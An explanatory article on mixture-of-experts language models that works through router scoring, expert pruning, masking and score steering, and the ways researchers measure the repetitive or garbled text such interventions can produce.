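# Why Removing Experts or Forcing Router Scores Can Make Mixture-of-Experts Models Produce Degenerate Text

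## What is a mixture-of-experts layer, and what do pruning and score steering change in it?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of the many parallel sub-networks in a layer, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert in the layer for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. This lets developers build models with very many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while keeping the computation for each token small.

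Anyone who has a mixture-of-experts model's files can delete experts or overwrite the scores that select them. This sometimes changes the model's writing little, but it can also make the text repetitive, garbled or irrelevant to the request.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a gating network that blended the outputs of several local experts. All the experts ran on every input, so each added expert increased the computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues avoided this by running only the few highest-scoring experts. GShard then put such layers inside a transformer (the architecture of almost all current language models) with more than 600 billion parameters. Designers have since tended to use many small experts instead of a few large ones. Kimi K2, one of the larger examples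 in Li's survey, runs 8 of its 384 experts per token, so it uses only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token.

### One token through one layer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this vector has 2,880 entries (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Attention first adds information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and adds its output. A dense model uses the same feed-forward network for every token in a layer, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces it with a pool of feed-forward networks called experts.

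Let x be the residual stream as it leaves attention. The layer rescales x to a standard size, which gives h, and the router multiplies h by a learned matrix W:

z = Wh

The result holds one number for each expert, its router score. Some models also add a fixed offset for each expert; *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) sets out the steps for gpt-oss-20b, which does. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

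pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the ratio between two experts' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their scores. An expert one point ahead of another gets about 2.7 times the other's probability, and an expert eight points ahead gets nearly 3,000 times.

Top-k selection comes next: the layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and leaves the rest idle. Call the selected set S. Each expert i in S takes the same h and produces a vector Eᵢ(h), as long as the residual stream itself. The layer multiplies each of these vectors by a weight gᵢ, which it derives from the probabilities, then sums them and adds the sum to the stream:

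y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), over the experts i in S

new x = x + y

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) use essentially this form of the layer. Because the layer adds y to x, the computation still runs when an expert is missing, but y is different and the next layer starts from the altered stream.

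Experts specialize by subject in some models, but not in all. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Mixtral model selected experts in almost the same proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles. The patterns it found were closer to syntax. For example, the indentation in computer code went to the same experts each time. Fayyaz and colleagues, however, cite an analysis of OLMoE, a fully open research model, that found experts for scientific writing and for code. Researchers therefore have to test each model to find out what it loses when an expert is removed.

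Sizes also vary a good deal. The table lists four models that researchers have often altered or that are recent enough to show the current scale. The figures for Mixtral come from Jiang and colleagues, those for Qwen3-30B-A3B from Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), those for gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and those for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026), a study of pruning for coding models.

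| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Experts in all | Parameters, total and active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 | 47 billion, 13 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 30 billion, 3 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 128 | 4 | 4,608 | 117 billion, 5 billion |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 10,240 | 36 billion, about 3 billion |

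The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Across all layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one token uses 384 of 6,144 experts, and the next token may use a different 384. All the experts must therefore sit in memory even though few are used at any moment. They make up nearly the whole model. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, the feed-forward part accounts for 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters.

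### Renormalisation, shared experts and load balancing

The equations don't specify how the weights gᵢ are computed from the probabilities pᵢ. The simplest choice is to use the probabilities directly, but they add up to one over all the experts, so those of the selected experts add up to less. Renormalisation divides each selected probability by their total so that the weights add up to one. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a layer with four experts, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, of which two run. Renormalisation raises the weights from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.571 and 0.429, which makes the two experts' combined output about 1.4 times as large.

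Mixtral and gpt-oss apply softmax to the top scores only, which is equivalent to renormalising. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the probabilities without renormalising them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) compares public models and describes further variants, such as the released code of DeepSeek-V3, which renormalises the weights and then multiplies them by 2.5. The comparison does not identify any convention as the best.

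Many MoE models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. It also splits large experts into smaller ones and runs more of them at a time. Running two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into quarters and running eight of the resulting 64 allows more than four billion. The Qwen Team used small experts without shared ones in Qwen3, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one shared expert and 256 routed experts in each layer. An intervention on the router leaves the shared expert running, so it still contributes to the layer's output.

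Load balancing belongs to training. Dai and colleagues warn of routing collapse, in which a model always selects the same few experts and the others never get enough practice. Uneven traffic also slows the hardware when different experts sit on different devices. The usual remedy is a penalty that training tries to keep low alongside the main objective of predicting text. In the version from *Switch Transformers* (2021), it is

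L = αN Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average probability the router gives it, and α a small constant, 0.01 in that work. An even spread gives the lowest value. *Function Over Form* (2026) sets several variants side by side. Developers can compute the penalty separately on each device or over the whole batch of training text. They can also do without a penalty and adjust a small bias on each expert's score as its load departs from the average. Balancing over the whole batch is the looser rule, since one document may use the experts unevenly as long as the batch does not. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) credits it with better specialisation, and Qwen3 uses it as well.

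Because of load balancing, a trained model has few idle experts to remove. When Jha ran 3.15 million tokens through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, every expert in every layer received some of them. Token counts don't measure how much each expert matters to the output, though, because an expert can handle its fair share of tokens and still do work that others could do nearly as well.

### White-box access and three interventions

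White-box access means the ability to read and change a model's weights and the values it computes as it runs, including router scores. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, while a customer who uses a model through a company's interface can only send and receive text. Running an open-weight model doesn't necessarily take unusual hardware, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it cannot revoke access or add its own safeguards once the weights are released.

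Hard pruning deletes an expert, or skips it whenever the router selects it. Developers usually prune to save memory, because someone who wants only a coding assistant would otherwise have to store thousands of experts that serve other purposes. Jha's program copies the model's files without the unwanted experts and drops the matching rows of the router's matrix W. Removing half the experts takes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 36 to 19 billion parameters. An expert without a row can't receive a score, so the next-ranked expert takes its slot, which is called refill. If the layer skips the expert instead, the slot stays empty and the layer sums fewer outputs.

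Masking prevents the router from selecting an expert while the model runs, but leaves the expert's parameters in place. A program can do this by setting the expert's score to minus infinity just before top-k selection. Masking saves no memory, but it takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, so researchers can switch an expert off, see how the output changes, and switch it back on. Masking and deletion can produce the same text. Jha tested this on a small synthetic model and got identical outputs from a pruned copy and from the original with the same experts masked. This equivalence relies on renormalisation. Without it, the weights given to the remaining experts' outputs depend on whether the softmax still includes the masked experts.

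Score steering overwrites router scores so that chosen experts are always or never selected. A forced expert is one whose score has been raised so that it runs for every token. Fayyaz and colleagues used score steering to make models follow a supplied document. They gave models questions with and without the passage that answers them, and recorded which experts ran more often on the words of the question when the passage was included. Then they promoted those experts and suppressed those with the opposite pattern. In one example, the document falsely states that Google developed the iPod. When asked who developed it, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" after. Faithfulness to the document rose by up to 27% on their tests, and scores on a separate reading test barely changed.

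Others steer to study the model. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) steered the colon that introduces a type name in Python code toward the experts that normally handle the colon in clock times. They did this in 32 of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Strings of digits replaced type names, rising from 9% to 79% of the model's output. A related technique, in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025), multiplies the weights of two experts that seem to support reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, without changing how the router selects 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to as much as 83.3%.

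### The balance of the layer

Pruning, masking and steering all reach the text by the same road, through the sum y that the layer adds to the residual stream. The balance of the layer is a convenient name for what they can change on the way: which experts run, with what weights, and how large their sum is and in what direction it points. (Load balancing is a separate matter. It concerns traffic over many tokens, whereas the balance of the layer concerns one token at a time.)

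Ali and colleagues' layer of four experts illustrates these changes. Suppose the layer renormalises its weights and someone prunes expert 1. The layer then runs experts 2 and 3 instead of experts 1 and 2. Expert 2's weight rises from 0.429 to 0.6, and expert 3, which would not otherwise have run, gets a weight of 0.4. The weights still add up to one, but they now multiply a different pair of vectors. If the layer does not renormalise and the remaining experts keep their original weights, the total weight falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

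The size of the sum does not follow from the weights alone. For two experts with outputs a and b and weights g₁ and g₂, the squared length of the sum is

|y|² = g₁²|a|² + g₂²|b|² + 2g₁g₂(a·b)

The last term is negative when a and b point in roughly opposite directions, and the two outputs then partly cancel. Removing one of them may make the layer's output larger, even though fewer experts contribute to it.

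Athmaram and colleagues conclude from experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B that an expert's identity determines the direction of its effect and its weight determines the size. The top-ranked expert for a token in this model usually has a weight of about 0.42. Adding eight points to a chosen expert's score raised its weight to about 0.96, which left almost nothing for the other seven. To separate the effect of the choice of expert from that of its weight, they then forced experts in at lower weights. An expert associated with religious words, set at 0.42, made such words about three and a half times as likely as in the unaltered model. Random experts had no such effect, and neither did the religion expert at a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight.

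The total weight given to the experts also matters. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen3 model, both of which could leave some selected slots empty. The version that rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one was consistently less accurate than the version that left them alone. The paper says this is likely because pre-training had calibrated the model to a certain total weight and rescaling inflated the layer's output beyond that level, but the experiments did not isolate this cause.

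Changing a layer's balance does not always ruin the text. The spread of predictions from Athmaram and colleagues' digit-writing model did not collapse, and the models that Fayyaz and colleagues steered still answered ordinary reading questions. But when Su and colleagues removed three specific experts of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the output became repetitive and uninformative, while removing experts at random made hardly any difference. Security research from 2026 describes gibberish as a frequent result of such interventions. These results raise the question of when changing a layer's balance ruins the text, and how often.

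## What counts as degenerate text, and how is it measured?

Degenerate text is output that is repetitive, garbled, empty or unrelated to the request. Ordinary mistakes don't count as degenerate. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a pruned model was asked when the Azores were discovered. It answered "the 15th century", where the original model had answered "Around 1427". The test marks the pruned model's answer as incorrect, but the answer is readable and not false.

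The word "gibberish" lumps together at least five different failures, and a measure that catches one of them can miss another completely.

### Loops, garble and answers that don't stop

In a verbatim loop, the model writes the same stretch of text again and again, often until it reaches the length limit. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, give the example of a text that keeps repeating "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes less exact loops, in which lists keep their format but several entries end up with the same answer.

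Garbled text has no pattern. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from a dense model with four billion parameters. The model wrote "step step step step" when a quarter of its parameters were gone, and strings of word fragments, capital letters, punctuation and scraps of code when more were gone.

A model can also write good sentences that have nothing to do with the request. This failure can be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. When Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from a model called Moonlight and let the next-ranked experts take their place, it still wrote programs with correct syntax, but they called functions that didn't exist. Such a program is useless, but it is still an attempt at the task. Empty output is easier to classify because the model ends its answer at once and leaves nothing to score.

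In the fifth failure, the model completes its work correctly but doesn't stop generating text. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed individual neurons from dense models trained for mathematics and code, and found two kinds of loop. In the first, the model reasons sensibly and gives a properly formatted answer, but doesn't produce the token that ends the text and instead repeats symbols or phrases. In the second, the reasoning itself breaks down, early or midway, into repeated symbols and nonsense. A program that cuts the text off after the answer repairs only the first kind.

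Siam and colleagues count both kinds together as "traps", meaning outputs that end in a loop or fail to end at all. At 30% pruning, their larger mathematics model fell into a trap on 99.7% of problems but still answered 68.7% correctly. At least 68% of its outputs must therefore have contained a correct answer and then run on. Both figures are needed, because the trap rate alone would suggest that the model had stopped working, and the accuracy alone would hide the traps.

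A model can hit the length limit without looping. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026), an unpruned reasoning model hit the limit on 11 of 120 programming problems because it was still working on them, and it looped on none. With three quarters of its experts removed, the model hit the limit on 44 problems and looped on all of them.

### Measures that score text the model did not write

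Perplexity is the usual first check on a compressed model. An evaluation program feeds the model an existing text, such as a Wikipedia article, and records the probability the model gives to each actual next token. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity can be computed without human grading, and it rises when a model is severely damaged. Ali and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1,434 on Wikipedia text after replacing three quarters of the experts in OLMoE with constants.

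The weakness of perplexity is that the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, which a damaged model may still do well. If it predicts token 50 poorly, the program still supplies the correct token 50 before the model predicts token 51. In free generation, the poor token stays and the model has to continue from it. Lee and colleagues retrained a pruned Llama model in two different ways. The first version had slightly better perplexity (21.7 against 22.3) and accuracy on standard tests (60.4% against 60.0%), but it fell into repetition in 7.3% of its texts, against 1.7% for the second.

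Lower perplexity can also accompany lower accuracy. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Ali and colleagues replaced a removed expert with either a constant equal to its average output or the next-ranked expert with renormalised weights. Using the next-ranked expert gave lower perplexity than using the constant (19.7 versus 22.7) but a 45% larger loss of accuracy.

Computing perplexity on the damaged model's output, with the undamaged model as the scorer, works even worse for loops. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, its next repetition is very easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that their unpruned model gave tokens inside a loop an average negative log-probability of 0.00003, against 0.68 for ordinary tokens. This is a perplexity of almost exactly 1 for the loop and about 2 for normal text, so the loop gets the better score.

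Multiple-choice accuracy has a related problem, because in the common form of the test the model doesn't write anything. The program appends each possible answer to the question, computes the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. The model only has to rank the right answer above three others, without having to generate it from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens.

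Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a dense model, in both ways. They set half its weights to zero and looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model failed to write the answer but still selected it from a list for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases the first token of the right answer had typically fallen to third or fourth place. A model that always writes its most probable token will then write something else, but the drop matters little when the program only compares four finished answers. Most of these failures may well be readable wrong answers, like the one about the Azores, so the experiment doesn't measure how often pruning produces gibberish. It does show that a pruned model can still select answers it can no longer write.

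The gap can be much wider in mixture-of-experts models. Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with constants, and each model kept more than 90% of its multiple-choice accuracy. But OLMoE fell from 45.5% to 2.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, and solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval. Guessing explains part of the difference, because it earns points on a multiple-choice test and almost none in written work. After allowing for chance, the models still kept 79% to 93% of their multiple-choice performance.

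Multiple-choice scores can also understate how much knowledge a pruned model retains. With half its experts pruned, one version of Moonlight chose "A" for 93% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In another version, which replaced the removed experts with small linear maps, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 37.7% once Ali and colleagues subtracted the model's average preference for each letter.

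Tests that make the model write are the better guide, but you can't tell from a score of zero what went wrong. Ali and colleagues had to examine the failed programs to learn that, in OLMoE and Moonlight, between 39% and 100% of those they classified were not valid Python. Before pruning, Moonlight's failures were mostly wrong answers.

### Repetition checks

A computer can detect loops directly, without a reference answer. Lee and colleagues define coverage, the share of a text that its most frequent N-gram accounts for. An N-gram is a sequence of N consecutive tokens. For an N-gram r in a text of T tokens,

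coverage(r) = N × (number of times r occurs) / T

A text's coverage is the highest value that any of its N-grams reaches. Lee and colleagues count a text as degenerate if its coverage is at least 30%, and a model's repetition rate is the percentage of its texts that are degenerate.

Take an invented answer to a question about cooking rice, and treat each word as one token:

*Rice needs water and heat. Stir it now and then. Stir it now and then. Stir it now and then.*

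The text has 20 words. With N set to 5, the most frequent N-gram is "stir it now and then", which occurs three times. Its coverage is 5 × 3 / 20 = 75%, far above the threshold.

The formula can overstate repetition. With N set to 10, the sequence "stir it now and then stir it now and then" starts at the sixth word and again at the eleventh. The two matches overlap, so the five words they share count twice and coverage comes to 100%, although the loop fills only three quarters of the text. Coverage can also be high in a very short text that repeats nothing. If the answer had stopped after the first "then", any five-word sequence would make up half of it. The program that Lee and colleagues used ignores sequences that occur only once. It also uses the distance between matches to find the full repeated segment, then measures how much of the output that segment covers.

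Other researchers use different criteria for degenerate text. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) measures the proportion of repeated four-word sequences, while Jha and Zhang et al. look for a pattern that continues to the end of the text.

| Source | What the program looks for | When it flags the text |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The most frequent sequence of 4 to 16 tokens | Coverage reaches 30% |
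| *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* | Repeated four-word sequences | They make up at least 80% of all four-word sequences |
| Zhang and colleagues | A pattern of 1 to 10 tokens at the end | It runs for at least 128 tokens, or fewer in a short text |
| Jha | A block of up to 6,000 characters at the end | It occurs six times in a row, or more if the block is very short |

Only the coverage rule flags the answer about rice. At most 12 of its 17 four-word sequences (71%) are repeats, and the loop is too short for the last two rules. Those rules are meant for runaway output, where the choice of pattern length matters more. Jha found that many repeated blocks were longer than 64 tokens, which a search for patterns of up to 10 tokens would miss. Repetition rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same rules.

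A well-chosen rule can be accurate. Jha's rule caught 72 of 74 replies that had run to the length limit, and it would have stopped only 2 of 360 replies that went on to solve their problem. Jha chose the rule using the same replies, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

The rate also depends on how the program picks each token. The unpruned Llama model in Lee and colleagues' study began repeating itself in 5.9% of texts when the program drew tokens at random from the most likely candidates, and in 26.6% when it always took the most probable one. A repetition rate for an altered model is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's rate under the same settings.

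These checks are worst at catching garbled text, because it hardly repeats. As Zhang and colleagues removed more and more of their model's 36 layers, the repetition rate rose until about 12 were gone, then dropped sharply when the output turned into incoherent strings. With almost no layers left, the model repeated single tokens and the rate climbed to 100%. A low rate can therefore come from a healthy model or from one that can no longer form a phrase to repeat. Lee and colleagues' program also misses empty answers, because it skips texts too short to contain a repeated sequence.

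Measures of variety have the opposite problem. Distinct-2, the number of different word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs, rises when text becomes a random jumble. It can also fail to show a difference between models. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares deleting experts with merging several into one. When writing email templates, the merged models gave 1.3 to 5.2 times as many runaway answers as the pruned ones, but their distinct-2 scores did not differ once the loops were excluded.

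### Grammar tests and judge models

Some researchers instead test whether the text is grammatical. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small language model trained on these labels to score text from 0 to 1, and treats 0.95 or more as fluent. This should catch a jumble of word fragments. But a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and a grammar score doesn't measure whether the text answers the request.

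A large language model acting as judge could detect both problems, depending on its instructions. Fayyaz and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3-27B-it rate the output of their steered models from 1 to 5. They instructed it to consider only grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, and to ignore factual accuracy and task success. They gave it the output without the request that prompted it.

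Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg and the model replies, "The committee approved the new timetable on Tuesday, and most passengers welcomed the change." A judge that follows these instructions has no reason to deduct a point. The judge might or might not penalize a loop, because a correct sentence stays correct when it appears forty times and the instructions don't mention repetition. High fluency scores are therefore good evidence that the text isn't garbled, weaker evidence that it doesn't loop, and no evidence that the model did what the user asked.

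Fayyaz and colleagues also checked whether the steered models still complied with 100 harmless requests, by searching the replies for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Every model complied with every request by this test. But nonsense would also have passed, because it contains no refusal phrase.

A mean rating also doesn't show how often an intervention ruins the text. Fayyaz and colleagues convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four, then report the mean. For 100 replies, a mean of 0.9 could come from 60 perfect replies and 40 with a small flaw that lowered their original rating by one point, or from 90 perfect replies and 10 of gibberish. Telling these cases apart requires the number of very low ratings as well as the mean.

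## What happens in a layer when an expert is removed, and can the others fill in?

Removing an expert first changes the layer's output y for tokens that would have used that expert. Other tokens get the same y from that layer as before. For the affected tokens, the size of the change depends on what the layer does with the empty slot and how much of the missing output the remaining experts can supply.

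### Three ways to lose an expert

Take a layer that renormalises its weights, so that they add up to one. Let w be the weight of the removed expert and f its output. If the layer skips the expert, the sum loses one term and everything else stays as it was:

change in y = −wf

If the layer drops the expert and renormalises, the remaining experts contribute y − wf with a total weight of 1 − w. Dividing by that total brings the weights back to one, and subtracting the original y gives

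change in y = w(y − f) / (1 − w)

With refill, the next-ranked expert also enters the sum. Call its output fᵣ and its relative weight v, which is its router probability divided by the total probability of the experts originally selected. The new sum is y − wf + vfᵣ and the new total weight is 1 − w + v, so

change in y = [w(y − f) + v(fᵣ − y)] / (1 − w + v)

Setting v to zero in the third formula gives the second. The new expert is a perfect substitute when the change is zero, which requires v(fᵣ − y) to equal w(f − y). This means its output differs from the layer's output in the same direction as the old expert's and, after weighting, by the same amount.

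Suppose a layer runs two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer's output is then (0.6, 0.4), a vector of length 0.72. The table shows the effect of removing the first expert. In the refill rows, a replacement expert has a relative weight of 0.3, and we consider three possible outputs for it.

| What the layer does | New output | Change in y | Length of the change |
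|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the expert | (0, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.60 |
| Drops it and renormalises | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 |
| Refills with an expert whose output is (1, 0) | (0.43, 0.57) | (−0.17, 0.17) | 0.24 |
| Refills with an expert whose output is (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 |
| Refills with an expert whose output is (−1, 0) | (−0.43, 0.57) | (−1.03, 0.17) | 1.04 |

Renormalising does more harm than skipping here, because it raises the second expert's weight from 0.4 to 1 and that expert's output points in a different direction. If the two outputs had been identical, renormalising would have left y unchanged, while skipping would have cut it by 60%. Refilling the slot helps a great deal if the replacement's output is similar to the missing expert's, but is worse than leaving the slot empty if it points the opposite way.

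The second formula multiplies the distance between y and f by w/(1 − w). With equal weights, this factor is 1.0 in a layer that runs two experts per token and 0.14 in a layer that runs eight. Removing one expert should therefore matter more in a model with few large experts, such as Mixtral, than in one with many small experts. The removal also affects more tokens in a model like Mixtral. If the router distributes tokens evenly, each of Mixtral's eight experts processes a quarter of the tokens in its layer, while each of the 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes one in sixteen.

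The real gap is probably smaller than these factors suggest. When experts' outputs point in different directions, averaging more of them makes y shorter, so it is fairer to measure the change relative to y's length. If all the outputs are equally long and at right angles to one another, losing one of k equally weighted experts changes y by 1/√(k − 1) of its length, which is 100% for two experts and 38% for eight. In practice, the weights are far from equal. The top-ranked expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B usually has a weight of about 0.42, which gives a factor of 0.72, so losing it is closer to losing one of two equally weighted experts than one of eight. The other seven have weights of about 0.08 each, which gives a factor of only 0.09 for losing one of them.

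Developers also tend to remove a fixed share of the experts rather than a fixed number. If someone deletes a quarter of them at random, the average token loses a quarter of its selected experts in either kind of model, but the losses are spread differently across tokens. In Mixtral, 54% of tokens would keep both of their experts and 4% would lose both. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about 9% would keep all eight, but almost none would lose all eight. In a model with few large experts, removal therefore affects fewer tokens but changes the affected ones more on average. This reasoning applies only when the experts are roughly alike, so it fails for super experts, the handful whose removal can break a model that has thousands of others.

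### Why weight and size do not settle the harm

Many pruning methods rank experts by how often the router selects them, by the size of their outputs, or by the two combined. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a small proof that these quantities can't determine which deletion changes y least. It uses three equally weighted experts whose outputs are single numbers instead of vectors. The outputs are 8, 3 and 10 in the first case, and 8, 3 and −10 in the second.

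| Expert removed | Change when the outputs are 8, 3 and 10 | Change when the outputs are 8, 3 and −10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Second | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Third | 1.5 | 5.2 |

The average is 7 in the first case, so the expert with output 8 is the safest to remove. In the second case, the −10 nearly balances the other two outputs and the average is 0.33, so the safest expert to remove is the one with output 3. The weights and output sizes are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those would remove the same expert both times and be wrong at least once.

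The second formula also means that, after renormalisation, the length of the change equals w times the distance between f and the remaining experts' combined output. An expert can therefore be easy to replace even if no other expert resembles it, as long as the remaining ones together produce nearly the same vector. Removing an expert with a small output can still change the layer's output substantially if that expert cancels part of what the others add.

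Refill can also change which expert is safest to remove. In another constructed example, with three experts, Song and Zheng found that the first was safest to remove without refill and the third was safest with it. The second had the smallest output but was not the safest to remove in either case.

Most pruning removes many experts at once, and the combined change isn't the sum of the single changes. If a token loses several experts with a total weight of W and the layer renormalises without refill, the change in y is the sum of the separate terms w(y − f), divided by 1 − W. The terms can reinforce or cancel each other. Song and Zheng measured this for the half of the experts that their method would delete. The terms partly cancelled in 29 of the 40 layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and in 42 of the 46 expert layers of GLM-4.7-Flash. Some cancellation is inevitable, since the terms sum to zero over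 all the experts that a token uses. Dividing by 1 − W partly offsets the cancellation by enlarging whatever remains.

The formulas are exact for one layer with a given input, but they are little help in predicting how the model's final output changes. Song and Zheng tested this in both models by switching off 192 experts one at a time, 32 in each of six layers, and measuring how far the next-token probabilities moved. They then ranked the experts by this shift and compared the result with the rankings predicted by several layer-level scores. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The exact refill formula did no better than simpler scores based on output size. Later layers evidently dampen some large changes and amplify some small ones, so the size of the change in y is at best a rough guide to the damage.

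### When deletion and masking are the same thing

Jha's test on a synthetic model, in which deleting experts and masking them gave identical outputs, rests on a short piece of algebra. Deleting experts removes their terms from the sum that softmax divides by, which raises every remaining probability by the same factor. The remaining experts keep their order, so top-k selection picks the same ones as it would with a mask. Renormalisation then divides each selected probability by the total of the selected ones, and the common factor cancels:

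gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), over the selected experts j

The deleted experts don't appear in this expression, so it makes no difference whether their parameters are still in memory.

The equivalence holds only if the mask acts before top-k selection, so that another expert fills the slot, and at least k experts remain in the layer. When the program deletes an expert, it must also delete everything that belongs to that expert. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the second model in Jha's study, multiplies each expert's weight by a learned scale after renormalising, so Jha's program also has to remove the deleted experts' scales.

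In a model that doesn't renormalise, the result depends on whether the mask is applied before or after the softmax. Ali and colleagues' layer of four experts has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the total weight is 0.7 before any removal. If the first expert is masked before the softmax, the second and third get weights of 0.5 and 0.333, which raises the total to 0.83. Deleting the expert has the same effect. If the mask comes after the softmax, their weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the total falls to 0.5. A pruned copy can't reproduce these lower weights unless it keeps the router rows of the deleted experts, because the original probabilities depend on those experts' scores.

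Three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash have no router scores to mask, because a fixed table assigns experts to each token in the vocabulary. To prune these layers, Song and Zheng had to rewrite the table so that every entry for a removed expert pointed to a similar expert that remained.

Where the conditions hold, results from permanently deleting experts also apply to masking the same experts at run time. Most of the evidence on whether the remaining experts can fill in comes from studies of permanent deletion.

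### How good are the substitutes?

In two models tested by Song and Zheng, when the next-ranked expert replaced a removed one, it supplied almost none of what was missing and mostly added something different. On about 786,000 tokens in each model, they compared the directions in which the two experts' outputs depart from the layer's original output. The average cosine between these directions was 0.11 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.10 in GLM-4.7-Flash, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

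Even so, refilling the empty slot with another expert changed the predicted damage very little. Compared with renormalising over the remaining experts alone, it raised the median damage score by 2.8% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and lowered it by 2.6% in GLM-4.7-Flash. The score rose for 85% of the experts in the first model but for only 14% in the second. In the third formula, the replacement expert adds its own unrelated vector, which tends to make the change in the layer's output larger, but its weight v also increases the denominator, which makes the change smaller. GLM-4.7-Flash runs only four experts per token, so the replacement has a larger weight there and the second effect is stronger.

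Ali and colleagues compared three substitutes for removed experts by their effect on the finished model. They removed the same experts each time and varied only what filled the empty slots. The first substitute was a constant, the missing expert's average output. The second was a small linear function of the token's vector, fitted to imitate the missing expert. The third was refill, which they ran both with weights that follow the model's convention from training and with weights that break it. The table gives the average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests with half the experts removed.

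| Model | Unpruned | Constant | Linear function | Refill, weights as in training | Refill, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8% | 49.1% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 61.2% | 56.5% |
| Moonlight | 71.5% | 60.2% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 58.4% |

A real expert from the same layer was at best 2.4 points better than a constant that ignores the token, and in Moonlight it was no better. This fits the nearly right angles that Song and Zheng measured. But these scores are only from multiple-choice questions, and models with constants did far worse when they had to write out solutions.

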